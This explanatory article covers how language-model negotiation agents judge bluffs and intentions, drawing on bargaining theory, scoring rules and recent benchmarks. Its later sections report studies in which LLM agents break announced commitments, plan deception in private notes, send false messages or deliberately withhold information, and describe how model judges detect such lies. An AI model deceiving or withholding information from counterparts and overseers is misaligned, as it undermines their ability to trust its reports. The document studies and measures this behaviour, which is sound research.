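# Measuring whether language model agents misjudge bluffs and intentions in negotiation

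## Bluffs, resolve and why they are hard to read

In a negotiation, parties who want different things try to agree on terms, such as a price, a border or the end of a strike. Neither side can check much of what the other says. A buyer may say she will walk away above a certain price, or a government may warn that it will fight over a province. The listener has to judge whether the claim is true, and people get this wrong often enough that historians have partly blamed several wars on such mistakes. In recent years, researchers and companies have begun using language models as negotiators, and the models also have to distinguish opponents who will hold firm from those who are bluffing.

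### From language model to negotiator

A large language model is a program that continues text using patterns learned from an enormous body of writing. It does nothing on its own, but becomes an agent, a model that takes actions over several turns, when ordinary software runs it in a loop.

Suppose a model is negotiating to buy a used camera. The operator writes instructions that give the model a role (buyer), a private limit ($200) and a list of permitted actions: send a message, make an offer, accept or walk away. The software adds the seller's latest message to the instructions, the model writes a reply, and the software identifies the action in the reply and carries it out. The loop then repeats. The seller is the counterpart, meaning the other side in the negotiation, and may be a person, another model or a fixed script. The same loop can run Diplomacy, a board game of alliances and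 betrayals, with a map of Europe instead of the camera and army orders instead of offers. It can also put the model in the role of a head of state, in a scenario with two nuclear powers and a menu of moves that runs from diplomatic protest to missile launch.

In each case the agent usually has only text to go on: the messages, the record of earlier moves and whatever the instructions disclose. It cannot hear a shaky voice, but this may matter less than it seems, because the main obstacle to reading an opponent is the opponent's incentives.

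### The motive to misstate

*An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956), later a chapter of Schelling's book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), uses the sale of a house as an example. The house is worth $20,000 to the buyer, who wants the seller to believe that he will pay no more than $16,000. The $20,000 is his reservation price, the worst price he will accept, and it is private information, meaning that he knows it and the seller does not. Any price between the two parties' limits leaves both better off than no sale, so the outcome depends on what each expects the other to accept. If the seller believes the buyer's claim, the buyer may save as much as $4,000. The buyer therefore has a reason to make the claim whether or not it is true, and the seller knows this.

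Here, a bluff is a threat or claim of firmness by a party that would not follow through. Schelling saw that bluffs are hard to identify. A buyer can lie about facts, such as his income. But suppose both sides know that he could pay $20,000, and he says he is determined not to pay more than $16,000. If the seller gives in, it is unclear whether the buyer fooled him. The buyer may have meant what he said, or may have meant it only because he was sure the seller would give in. He may not know himself what he would have done if the seller had refused.

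In negotiations between governments, what one side can't see is often the other's resolve, meaning how much loss it will accept before giving way. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asks why rational leaders sometimes fail to reach a settlement that both sides would prefer to war. Such a settlement should always exist, because war harms both sides and they could agree to the same division without fighting.

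In his model, state A takes some share of a disputed good, and state B either accepts this or goes to war. Let the good be worth 1, let p be A's chance of winning a war, and let c be the harm war would do to B, relative to the value of the good. Fighting is then worth 1 − p − c to B, so B will accept A taking any share up to p + c and will fight over anything larger. B's resolve is greater when c is lower.

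An example with illustrative numbers (not Fearon's own) shows how uncertainty about an opponent's resolve can lead to war even when neither side reasons badly. With p at 0.5, a firm B whose war cost is 0.1 tolerates A taking up to 0.6, and a weak B whose war cost is 0.3 tolerates up to 0.8. If A knew which it faced, it would take exactly that much and nobody would fight. Suppose instead that A knows only that 60 in 100 such opponents are weak, and that A's own war cost is 0.1, so fighting is worth 0.4 to it. Taking 0.6 is safe, but taking 0.8 yields 0.8 against a weak opponent and 0.4 against a firm one, an average of 0.64. A therefore does better on average by taking 0.8, which leads to war in 40 cases out of 100.

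A cannot find out whether B is firm by asking, because a weak B would also claim to be firm so that A would demand less. Economists call such a message cheap talk. Sending it carries no penalty, so firm and weak parties can both send it. Fearon let B make any announcement before A moved and showed that, as long as A does not choose its demand at random, A makes the same demand whatever B announces, so the risk of war does not change.

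Fearon's historical example is July 1914. On the 21st the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning was true, but it did little to change minds in Berlin, where leaders knew that Russia had a motive to exaggerate. Three days earlier the German secretary of state had predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Leaders could also have a motive to understate their intentions. The German chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, played down his support for Austria's plans so as not to look like the aggressor, and for the same reason avoided asking London directly what it would do. Fearon thinks this may be why the British foreign secretary did not see the need for a sharper warning until 29 July, when retreat had become much harder.

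The result about cheap talk has limits, so an observer can't safely ignore all talk. Fearon allowed that costless messages can matter in some bargaining, for instance to show a willingness to negotiate seriously, and that parties who meet repeatedly may build reputations worth protecting. Trager, in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, goes further, describing a case in which Germany conveyed its position to Russia through private diplomatic channels. Germany staked nothing before a domestic audience, incurred no explicit cost and committed itself to very little, so most theories imply that the message should have carried no information.

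### One hundred disputes

An observer can calculate how much a threat should change their mind. In 100 hypothetical disputes, 40 opponents are resolved and 60 are not. Resolved opponents always threaten, and the others threaten half the time. That makes 40 real threats and 30 bluffs, so a threat is real with probability 40/70, or 0.571.

This figure is a posterior: the probability that a party should hold after combining its starting estimate with the evidence by Bayes' rule. Before hearing anything, the observer should put the chance of facing a resolved opponent at 0.40; the threat raises it to 0.571. In general, if r is the share of resolved opponents and b is the rate at which the others bluff, the posterior after a threat is

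r / (r + (1 − r) × b).

An observer who knows that 40 in 100 opponents are resolved, and who applies the rule correctly, can still misjudge a threat because of a false belief about b. An observer who thinks that weak opponents threaten 80% of the time expects 48 bluffs on top of the 40 real threats, and so puts the probability that a threat is real at 0.40/0.88, or 0.455. That is about 12 percentage points too low, and it makes the threat seem more likely to be a bluff than real when the opposite is true. Whether this error also leads to a worse decision depends on how much the observer would lose by conceding and by fighting.

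| Share of weak opponents who threaten | Threats in 100 disputes | Bluffs among them | Chance that a threat is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40 | 0 | 1.000 |
| 10% | 46 | 6 | 0.870 |
| 50% | 70 | 30 | 0.571 |
| 80% | 88 | 48 | 0.455 |
| 100% | 100 | 60 | 0.400 |

The bottom row shows what Fearon calls cheap talk. When every weak opponent threatens, a threat leaves the observer's estimate at its starting value of 0.40. The top row shows a threat that only resolved opponents make.

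An observer who correctly puts the bluffing rate at 50% but believes that only about 29 in 100 opponents are resolved will also give the wrong answer of 0.455. We therefore can't tell from the answer alone which belief was wrong.

### Paying to be believed

To make its resolve more believable, a resolved party needs a message that weak parties are reluctant to copy. Such a message is called a costly signal, which is an act with a downside that weak parties are less willing to accept than resolved ones. The act is evidence of resolve only because of this difference, however large the downside is.

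Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two costly ways for a leader to signal resolve. The first is to sink costs, by spending money that can't be recovered whether or not a fight follows, as when a government mobilises troops. A government that cares little about the issue would rather keep the money. The second is to tie hands, by arranging to suffer later, but only on backing down. For example, a president who publicly promises to defend an ally gives voters grounds to punish a retreat. Political scientists call that punishment an audience cost, and the president avoids it if the threat works or is carried out.

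Schelling's house buyer can also commit himself to a limit by making an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would then cost him over $21,000 in total for a house worth $20,000, so $16,000 really is his limit, and he can prove it by showing the seller the contract. Schelling notes that this can fail in two ways. The seller may find the third party and pay to release the buyer from the bet. Or the seller may have already committed to accepting no less than $19,000, in which case there is no sale.

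In Fearon's 1997 model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, which would put the observer in the top row. Leaders also do better on average by tying their hands, though at a greater risk of war. Fearon presented the lack of bluffing partly as a puzzle, because real leaders do sometimes bluff, and later work has found several cases where the result does not hold. Mobilisation, the standard example of a sunk cost, also raises the chance of winning and so changes the sender's own reasons to fight. Slantchev's (2005) model in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* includes both effects, and it allows bluffing.

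*Designing Signals for Deterrence* (Sawada, Boleslavsky and colleagues, 2026), a theory paper, tests the usual reading of a costly signal as a sign of resolve. It asks what happens if a state commits to a signalling rule, perhaps through a law or an automated system, before it learns how resolved it will be. Because the rule already settles which type sends which signal, the signal no longer has to be costly enough to deter imitators. The two actions only have to look different. The state wants to incur the small remaining cost as rarely as possible, so it assigns the costly action to whichever type is less common. If it expects to be resolved in 80 cases out of 100, it has the weak type take the costly action in the other 20. An observer who infers resolve from a costly act, as the textbook advises, would mistake this sender's weakness for resolve. The paper also shows that bluffing returns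 when audience costs are too small to deter weak parties.

The other assumption is that the sender stays the same. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, discuss how the United States might reassure rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. The standard models give each state a fixed "type", its hidden degree of aggressiveness or resolve. But governments change their personnel, and people change their aims, so a signal that was honest when sent may be a poor guide to what the sender does later. This problem is especially clear for an agent whose operator can rewrite its instructions between rounds.

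Human receivers do not read costly signals quite as the models require. Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon (2018) ran a survey experiment on members of the Israeli parliament and found that both sunk costs and tied hands changed their assessments of resolve. How credible a signal seemed varied considerably between leaders, and was more closely related to their foreign policy dispositions than to their political or military experience. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) reports experiments in which low sunk costs and lightly tied hands were no more credible than costless talk, and only high costs made receivers more likely to believe the sender. In the three controlled experiments in Quek's *Are Costly Signals More Credible?*, participants randomly assigned high resolve were more likely to sink costs, as theory predicts, but receivers did not give way as senders expected. Agreement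 with human judges would therefore be a doubtful standard of accuracy for an agent.

### Two opposite dangers

Jervis (1988), in *War and Misperception*, restates two models of how misreading an opponent can lead to conflict, both from his book *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976). In the first, which he associates with the Second World War, an aggressor underestimates how willing other states are to fight, pushes too far and provokes a war. In the second, the spiral model, associated with the First World War, two states that could have bridged their differences each exaggerate the other's hostility. Each arms or threatens in what it regards as self-defence, and each takes the other's response as proof of aggressive intent.

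The remedies for these two errors conflict, because visible firmness guards against the first but makes the second more likely, and concessions that calm a frightened state may encourage a predatory one. Jervis thought that states overestimate hostility more often than they underestimate it, partly because leaders who know their own intentions are peaceful assume that everyone else can see it. But he was cautious about blaming wars on misjudgment. Hitler doubted in the summer of 1939 that Britain would fight, but in Jervis's view a correct estimate would not have prevented the war. Rising tension does not prove a misunderstanding either. Japan and the United States moved toward war through the 1930s because their aims in China were incompatible.

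The two dangers are separate errors, not opposite ends of a scale from trust to suspicion. One is misjudging how much the opponent will bear and the other is misjudging what the opponent wants, so an observer can make both at once. *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, a course handout on Jervis's models from MIT OpenCourseWare, describes how this happens inside a spiral. In its account, a state that cannot see how threatening it looks takes the other side's anger for malice, and also for a bluff that will collapse when called.

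Jervis's example is Korea in 1950. As American troops moved toward the Yalu River on the Chinese border, Secretary of State Dean Acheson saw no danger that China would intervene to defend itself, because he believed the Chinese knew the United States was no threat to them. When China did intervene, American leaders were still sure it had had no reason to fear the United States, so they concluded that only unremitting hostility could explain the attack.

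## What counts as a misjudgment and how to score it

A single bad outcome is weak evidence of bad judgment, because sound reasoning from incomplete evidence often produces a wrong answer. Acheson's reading of China, for example, looks like an obvious misjudgment in hindsight, but he may have reasoned soundly from the evidence he had.

In the 100 hypothetical disputes described earlier, 40 threats were real and 30 were bluffs. An observer who rates every threat 57.1% likely to be real, and gives way each time, will give way to all 30 bluffs, even though the estimate was right on the evidence every time. An observer who dismisses every threat as a bluff will be right 30 times, but only by luck. The fair standard for a single estimate is therefore the posterior. Where nobody can calculate the posterior, estimates can be scored against outcomes instead, but only over many cases.

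### Inaccuracy, bias and miscalibration

Suppose an agent is buying cameras from four sellers and estimates the lowest price each will accept. Missing one seller's limit by $10 proves little. If it guesses $10 too high for two sellers and $10 too low for the other two, it is off by $10 on average but unbiased, because the misses cancel. If it guesses $10 too high for all four, it is just as accurate but biased toward thinking sellers are firmer than they are.

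A high limit makes a seller firm but a buyer soft, so an agent that overestimates everyone's limit overestimates the resolve of sellers and underestimates that of buyers. Anyone who pools the two roles has to reverse the sign of the error in the estimated limit for one of them, or a consistent bias in judging resolve may cancel out in the average.

An observer is miscalibrated when its stated probabilities don match how often it is right. Suppose an observer rates half of all threats 90% likely to be real and the other half 10%, when 60% of the first group and 40% of the second are real. Its estimates average 50%, which is also the share of all threats that are real, so it has no overall bias, but it is badly overconfident. Cui and Lin (2026) report a real case in *Distilling Bayesian Belief States into Language Models for Auditable Negotiation*. They trained a small language model to read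 dialogues in which two people divide food, water and firewood for a camping trip, and to give probabilities for how one of them ranks the three. Across 1,054 turns, the model gave the ranking it rated most likely an average probability of 72.5%, and that ranking was correct 51.8% of the time.

Good calibration isn't enough either, because the observer who answers 57.1% to every threat is perfectly calibrated but can't tell a bluff from a real threat.

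### Scoring the 70 threats

Let e be an estimate, t the true value and n the number of cases. Then

mean absolute error = (1/n) × Σ |e − t|

signed error = (1/n) × Σ (e − t).

For probabilities, let p be the stated chance that a threat is real, and let y be 1 if it is real and 0 if it is a bluff. Then

Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (p − y)².

Many studies ask only for a verdict, "bluff" or "real", and two rates describe how good the verdicts are:

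hit rate = bluffs called bluffs / all bluffs

false-alarm rate = real threats called bluffs / all real threats.

The table applies all five to the 70 threats. A negative signed error means that the observer underestimates resolve. Each observer calls "bluff" when the stated chance is below 0.5. The observer in the last row uses an extra clue to sort the threats into a group of 40, of which 32 are real, and a group of 30, of which 22 are bluffs.

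| Stated chance that a threat is real | Mean absolute error | Signed error | Brier score | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.571 every time | 0.490 | 0.000 | 0.245 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.455 every time | 0.506 | −0.117 | 0.259 | 100% | 100% |
| 1.000 every time | 0.429 | +0.429 | 0.429 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.800 for 40 threats, 0.267 for 30 | 0.350 | 0.000 | 0.175 | 73% | 20% |

Mean absolute error is a poor score for probabilities of yes-or-no events, because an observer can lower its expected error by rounding a likely event up to a certainty. The gullible observer in the third row therefore scores better than the one in the first row, whose estimate is exactly right. The Brier score ranks them correctly. Absolute error works well for quantities such as a reservation price, as long as the signed error appears next to it.

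The hit rate is also useless by itself. The observer in the second row catches every bluff by calling everything a bluff.

The first two rows differ by only 0.014 on the Brier score. If a share s of threats is real and an observer always answers q, the expected score is

s(1 − q)² + (1 − s)q² = s(1 − s) + (q − s)².

The first term on the right is 0.245 whatever constant answer the observer gives. Only the second term measures the observer's error, and squaring shrinks that error from 0.117 to 0.014. An experiment would need nearly 300 threats before a gap of 0.014 reached twice its standard error.

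But the same gap can reverse a decision. Suppose an observer loses 5 by giving way. If it stands firm, it loses 10 when the threat is real and nothing when it is a bluff. With a 0.571 probability that the threat is real, the observer would lose 5.71 on average by standing firm, so it should give way. An observer that puts the probability at 0.455 expects to lose only 4.55, so it stands firm. Over the 70 threats, 40 of which are real, it loses 400 instead of 350. If it lost only 4 by giving way, it would give way at either probability, and the error would do no harm.

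### One name, several scales

When there are more than two possible answers, the Brier score adds up the squared distances for all of them, and papers then shrink the sum in different ways. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, ask bargaining agents whether the counterpart's stance is conciliatory, neutral or aggressive. They halve the sum, so a uniform guess over the three stances scores

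1/2 × [(2/3)² + 2 × (1/3)²] = 0.333.

Cui and Lin divide by the number of possible answers. They have six, one for each way of ranking three items, so a uniform guess scores

1/6 × [(5/6)² + 5 × (1/6)²] = 5/36 = 0.139.

A reader comparing the papers might think 0.139 is much the better score, though both scores are what guessing with no information would produce. The two conventions agree when there are two answers, where a coin flip scores 0.25, but differ when there are more. Under the halving rule, a uniform guess over six answers would score 0.417.

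One way to compare such results is to set each score against that of a uniform guess on the same task. Cui and Lin's best system, in which a language model rates each ranking against the dialogue and a separate step applies Bayes' rule, scored 0.085, or 39% below the uniform guess. The small model they trained to imitate it scored 0.114, or 18% below. A much larger model that they only prompted scored 0.194, which is 40% above and therefore worse than the uniform guess. That last figure may partly reflect how the researchers obtained the large model's probabilities. They asked it five times and used the vote shares, so when all five votes agreed, one ranking was assigned 100%, however unsure the model was.

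### Where the true answer comes from

Scoring an agent's judgment requires knowing the true answer, which is hard to establish when the question is what someone intended. To establish it, experimenters can script the counterpart, record a model's private plans, or ask people to label their own messages.

Zhang and colleagues script the counterpart in their benchmark, TERMS-Bench. A program draws a hidden reservation price, urgency and stance, then follows fixed rules for making and accepting offers. A language model only puts the program's moves into words. Because the experimenters know the hidden values and the rules, they can calculate the posterior after every round and tell a bad estimate from bad luck, which no other source of truth allows.

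Their posterior is a demanding standard, though. It uses the labels for tone and bargaining posture from which the language model writes each message, while the agent sees only the wording. The agent also doesn't know which of six behaviour patterns the counterpart is following, which in terms of the 100 disputes means it doesn't know the bluffing rate. Some of its shortfall from the posterior therefore comes from missing information rather than poor inference. The counterpart is also a script with no intentions beyond its settings, so a good score shows that an agent can read this script, but not that it can read people or other models, which may bluff differently.

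Private records let experimenters study counterparts that make up their own bluffs. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, put five language models at a time into simple games lasting ten rounds. In each round, every model first writes a private plan, then announces a move to the others, then chooses its actual move. If the move differs from the announcement, the model has broken a commitment. If the announcement already differed from the plan, the researchers count the break as premeditated:

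premeditation rate = broken commitments where announcement ≠ plan / all broken commitments.

Knowing an agent's plan adds a lot to a comparison of its words and actions, which is all that a record of signals and actions in a simulated crisis allows. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, where one player must make a sacrifice or everyone loses, GPT-5.2 often announced one thing and did another, but only 4.5% of those breaks were premeditated. Mostly it seems to have changed its plan after seeing the other announcements. An observer who believed its announcement in those cases would have judged its plan at the time correctly, even though its move turned out to be different.

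An agent that breaks a commitment isn't necessarily being hostile. In the Diner's Dilemma, players split a bill equally and each orders a cheap or an expensive meal. A group of Llama 4 models broke 98.4% of their commitments by announcing expensive meals and then ordering cheap ones, which left them better off than if they had all ordered expensive meals.

The private plan is also generated text, so it can't establish what went on inside the model. The researchers note that it may not reflect the process that produced the move, and they therefore describe the premeditation as self-reported.

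An earlier experiment, *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), measured lying without access to the models' plans. The experimenters assigned each model an announcement and counted it as lying if its action differed. Nine models did this in 56.6% of scenarios on average. Assigning the announcements makes the comparison between models fair, because every model is in the same position. But a model that ignores a promise it never made isn't bluffing in Schelling's sense, so the 56.6% is better read as a measure of how often models act against an announcement they were given.

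People can also report their own intentions, as Diplomacy players have done by marking each message they sent as honest or deceptive. Such reports are the most direct evidence of what a sender meant at the time, and no script or game record contains them. But they depend on the sender's candour and self-knowledge, and a sender as unsure of his own resolve as Schelling's house buyer could not label his own threat honest or deceptive. They also do not show whether the sender later followed through, since someone may promise support sincerely and withdraw it two turns later.

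### Does the test produce the deception?

In some of the games in *When Agents Lie*, over 90% of broken commitments were premeditated. In *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss* (2026), Shi, Zhang and colleagues ask whether this rate is high because the models habitually scheme or because of the test itself.

There are good reasons to doubt the test. Each model had to make an announcement in every round. Before announcing, it had to state what it planned to do and what it would say, which encourages it to treat these as separate choices. It then saw its plan again, both when it announced and when it moved, so a model that merely stayed consistent with its plan would count as premeditating.

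The new experiment removed these features. *The Structure of Deception*, Shi's master's thesis (2026), gives the full account. Four copies of GPT-5.4 explore four regions around a settlement that uses one unit of food and one of water per round and dies if either runs out. Each agent sees only what happens in its own region. In each of ten rounds, it writes a private plan, may send one public and one private message, and then moves, gathers, deposits or stays put. The instructions include no payoff table and do not mention honesty or deception. Each agent has a one-sentence goal. In one version all four must keep the settlement alive, in another each tries to finish with the most resources, and a third mixes the goals. The researchers ran each version 50 times.

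Fixed rules checked every message against a log of what its sender had seen, and marked it as deceptive if it invented something, left out a notable event or made a quantity vague. A language model then compared each agent's plan with those labels to decide whether the deception was planned. It also counted a round as planned deception if the agent planned to withhold information and sent nothing.

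| | All cooperative | Mixed | All competitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive share of checkable messages | 28.65% | 19.31% | 21.65% |
| Deceptive messages per 100 agent-rounds | 23.25 | 14.20 | 7.95 |
| Agent-rounds with planned deception | 4.75% | 10.15% | 24.65% |
| Agent-rounds with unplanned deception | 20.10% | 12.20% | 6.15% |
| Planned rounds with no deceptive message | 61.1% | 85.2% | 92.9% |

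The cooperative agents sent the most false messages and planned the least deception. The competitive agents planned about five times as much, but nearly all of it was keeping quiet. They sent fewer than half as many messages as the cooperative agents, so the gap between the two groups looks modest per message and large per round. Whether competition makes agents more deceptive therefore depends on the measure. Shi concludes that a premeditation rate is a joint property of the model, the test protocol and the goals.

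That conclusion seems right, though the experiment doesn't show which part of the protocol matters. The mandatory announcement, the payoff table and the named stages all disappeared at once, as Shi acknowledges, and the models changed too. The definition of deception is also open to dispute. The rules count true second-hand news about a region as an invention if the sender never went there, which could inflate the figures for cooperative agents that pass on what they hear. It's also debatable whether an agent's silence deceives anyone when nobody has asked it to report.

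Tests of misjudgment need to cover silence as well as false messages. A benchmark that measured only whether an agent can spot false messages would have missed almost all of the planned deception among the competitive agents. To detect it, an observer in that game would have needed to notice which regions nobody was reporting on.

### Language models as judges

Many of these labels come from a language model that reads a transcript and decides whether someone lied, because reading thousands of games would take people too long. When Shi instead searched the private plans for telltale keywords, about 94% of the positives were false, compared with less than 5% for the model judge.

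Researchers usually validate a judge by comparing it with people, often using Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If two readers each call half of the messages lies, they will agree on half by chance, so 90% agreement gives a kappa of 0.8. In *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), two people labelled 60 dialogues without seeing the judge's answers, and half of the dialogues were held out until the judge's instructions were final. A candidate judge had to reach a kappa of at least 0.70, with at most 15% false positives, on both halves. GPT-5.1 passed with a kappa of 0.815 and 9.3% false positives.

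"False positives" here means the share of the judge's lie labels that the human readers rejected. Unlike the false-alarm rate defined above, which is a share of the honest messages, this share depends on how common lies are. If a judge catches 90% of lies and wrongly flags 10% of honest messages, 10% of its flags are wrong when half of the messages are lies, but half are wrong when only one message in ten is a lie. A judge that passes a test on a sample with many lies may therefore be unreliable in ordinary negotiations.

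A judge could agree perfectly with people and still be wrong about what the sender intended. In *Lies We Can See* (2026), readers looked for deception by an imposter in 48 game logs. Two people agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.792, and people agreed with the model judge nearly as well, at 0.709. But the people and the judge were all inferring the imposter's intent from outside, so they could share the same mistakes. In *Confidently Deceptive* (2026), people confirmed 94.4% of the judge's deceptive labels, and the judge found 88.9% of the responses that people considered deceptive. These figures exclude responses that people marked as unclear, which are presumably the hardest to judge. The paper warns that "agreement between judges is not accuracy", since nobody has a true label for the responses.

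Judging awareness is harder still. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, GPT-5.1 read the written reasoning behind 20,428 broken promises and scored each from 1 (no mention of the announcement) to 5 (strategic reasoning about it). For most models, the majority of broken promises came with no stated awareness, but a model can take a promise into account without mentioning it. The study also relied on a single judge, made by the same company as three of the nine models it scored.

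Credulity is also hard to score because the judge has to infer what an agent believed from what it did. An agent can be right to give way to a threat even if it thinks the threat is probably a bluff. If it would lose 10 points by resisting a real threat, none by resisting a bluff, and 2 by giving way, it should give way whenever it thinks the threat is more than 20% likely to be real. A judge who knows the threat was a bluff may still call the agent gullible. Hiding the outcome from the judge removes the hindsight but doesn't reveal what the agent believed. Experimenters can get closer to that by asking the agent for a probability before it moves, and scoring the answer against the posterior or, over many cases, against what the counterparts did.

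## Inferring an intention and acting on it

Asking an agent for a probability before it moves shows what it can say about its counterpart, but not whether it uses that estimate to choose its move. Many tests of theory of mind, the ability to infer what another party believes, wants and intends, have the same limitation because they only ask questions. An agent that answers them well may still bargain as if it knew nothing about the other side, so answering and acting need separate tests.

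### Questions about other people's negotiations

In *NegotiationToM*, Chan, Cheng and colleagues (2024) built a test from the same camping-trip dialogues that Cui and Lin later used. The test has three kinds of question about each round. A desire question asks how a participant ranks food, water and firewood. A belief question asks how one participant thinks the other ranks them. An intention question asks what someone was trying to do with a particular message, such as build rapport or find out what the other person wants.

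In one dialogue, the second participant says, "I really need food too. I don't care much for water either," and proposes to take three packages of firewood, two of food and one of water. The correct answer to the belief question is that the first participant thinks the second ranks food first, firewood second and water last. In the next round, the second participant gives up a package of food but still wants all the firewood, and the correct answer now puts firewood first.

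The 2024 models did significantly worse than people on these questions, even when told to reason step by step. Those models are now several generations old, so the result is mainly of historical interest.

The design still matters because it was meant to answer a common objection to such tests. Earlier tests used templates or model-written text, and a model could often find the answer from patterns in the wording without working out what anyone thought. Chan and colleagues used human dialogues to avoid this, but people leave obvious cues too. Searching for the word "need" would work well on the example above. Cui and Lin provide a rough check on the same dialogues. When they replaced their language model with simple keyword rules, the Brier score worsened from 0.085 to 0.134, barely better than a uniform guess. Keywords alone therefore don't reveal much about people's private rankings.

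For bluffs, the answer key is a bigger problem than the cues. *NegotiationToM* marks as correct the ranking that the conversation so far suggests, even if the participant was privately given a different one. A reader who believed every claim could therefore score well even when someone lied about their needs. Cui and Lin's later test fixes this by scoring probabilities against the private ranking after every turn. But the model is still reading a finished conversation, so its answers don't affect the negotiation.

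### Waiting out a feint

*Self-Driving Negotiator* (Kumar, 2026) requires an agent to infer an unfamiliar driver's intention and act on it. The agent drives a car using text alone. Every half-second of simulated time, it receives a description of positions, speeds and recent movements, and replies with a manoeuvre and an acceleration. In one scenario, two cars approach a junction with no signals, and the agent has to work out whether the other driver intends to drive through or give way. Always going causes a collision in half the episodes, and always stopping never gets the agent across. The score depends on what the car does, not on how well the agent explains its choice.

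Kumar first tried to make the task harder by adding random noise to the other car's movements. This didn't work, because an agent can average out the noise over several turns. Withholding information worked better. At the middle level, both kinds of driver look the same until the agent is close. At the hardest level, the other driver starts by signaling the opposite of what they intend. A driver who means to go through will brake gently, as if giving way, and then drive on as soon as the agent moves.

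That driver is firm but pretends to be soft, which is the reverse of bluffing, but the defence is similar. A driver gives up almost nothing by braking gently and can easily undo it, so the agent should wait until the other car stops.

| Model | Success rate without feints | Success rate at the hardest level |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | about 1.00 | about 1.00 |

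Kumar concludes that Qwen and DeepSeek react to the latest cue while Gemini waits for a commitment, but the evidence is thin. Kumar gives hardest-level results for only these three models and doesn't say how many episodes they cover. The starting scores of 0.90 also differ from Qwen's 0.83 and DeepSeek's 0.98 in the main runs of 200 episodes. If each figure came from 20 episodes, DeepSeek's fall would be only a little over twice its standard error.

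Gemini might also have done well at the junction just by being cautious. In another scenario, a pedestrian either crosses the road or steps toward it and stops short. Gemini's success rate there was 0.49, compared with 0.96 at the junction in the main runs, and DeepSeek's was 0.17, compared with 0.98. A program that always drove on would have scored 0.61. DeepSeek failed mostly by waiting until time ran out. A test needs both scenarios because habitual caution can raise a model's score at the junction and lower it at the crossing, regardless of how well the model judges intentions.

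Choosing the right manoeuvre isn't always enough to succeed either. At the junction, Mistral Small's manoeuvres matched the other driver's intention 92% of the time, but it succeeded in only 58% of episodes. Because the 92% measures what the agent did and can't show what it had inferred, it doesn't establish Kumar's interpretation that the model recognises intentions but fails to execute.

### Reading an estimate from inside the model

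In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) looked for that inference inside the model. They tested Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B, whose internal calculations anyone can inspect, on three games with hidden information.

In the repeated matrix game, two players choose A or B at the same time, and a table in the instructions gives the points for every combination. The opponent plays A with a fixed probability, which the model has to estimate from earlier rounds. In the poker game, three players each hold one card from a deck of 20 and bet over up to three rounds, and the highest card among the players still in wins. The model has to estimate what the others hold. In The Chameleon, four players see a list of 16 words. Three know which word is secret, and the fourth, the chameleon, has to hide that it doesn't. Each player gives a one-word clue, and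 then they vote on who the chameleon is.

As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called a hidden state. A linear probe is a simple formula that tries to predict some fact from those numbers:

estimate = W × h + b.

Here h is the hidden state, and W and b are weights that the researchers fit to examples. When the answer is a probability, a further step converts the output into probabilities that add up to 1. Sobotka and colleagues recorded the hidden state just before the model chose its action, and they fitted the probe without changing the model. For the matrix games, they recorded it in 4,000 separate games, fitted the probe on 65% of them, used 15% to choose its settings and tested it on the rest. They called the probe's output the model's internal belief. For comparison, they gave the model the same record of play and asked it for the answer.

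The internal estimate was more accurate than the spoken one for four of the five hidden facts: the opponent's strategy, the opponent's card, the chameleon's identity and the matrix game's equilibrium (a pair of strategies where neither player would gain by switching strategy alone). The exception was the secret word. The researchers could not use an ordinary probe for it, so they used a cruder method, comparing the hidden state with the model's own representation of each word.

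Sobotka and colleagues conclude that the models hold accurate information that they don't express. But part of the probe's advantage may come from its training, because the researchers fitted it to thousands of correct answers, while the model had to answer without any. If the hidden state consistently encoded an estimate 10 percentage points too high, the probe would learn to subtract 10. The result shows that the hidden state contains more information than the model's stated answer, but not that the model privately reached the better answer and then gave a different one.

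Internal estimates also got worse when the inference took more steps. In the simplest version, the instructions said the opponent was one of two types, for example one that played A 28% of the time and one that played it 63%. The model only had to count, and for the larger models the probe identified the type more than 75% of the time. When each type behaved differently in red and blue rounds, accuracy fell below 65%. When the model had to work out each type's behaviour from its payoffs, accuracy was sometimes close to chance. Judging resolve is most like the last task, since it means predicting behaviour from what the other side stands to gain or lose.

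### Learning less from each new move

Sobotka and colleagues also checked whether the estimates changed as Bayes' rule requires. Suppose a model thinks the two types in the example above are equally likely, and the opponent plays A. The odds that it is the 28% type should be multiplied by 0.28/0.63, or 0.44, which takes the probability from 50% to 31%. In general, the log-odds should change by

log [P(move | first type) / P(move | second type)].

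The researchers compared the actual changes with the correct ones using correlation and slope. The correlation shows whether estimates moved in the right direction and by more when the evidence was stronger. The slope shows whether they moved far enough. Both are necessary because a model that always made half the correct change would have a perfect correlation but a slope of 0.5. In the example, its estimate would move from 50% only to 40%.

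Early in the matrix games, Llama's internal estimates changed by about the right amount. The correlation for internal estimates had fallen below half its initial value by the tenth round, and by the third turn in poker and The Chameleon. Llama's slope fell too, so it was increasingly underreacting to new moves, not just changing its estimates in the wrong direction. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which reasoned in writing before they answered, showed a slower decline in their spoken estimates.

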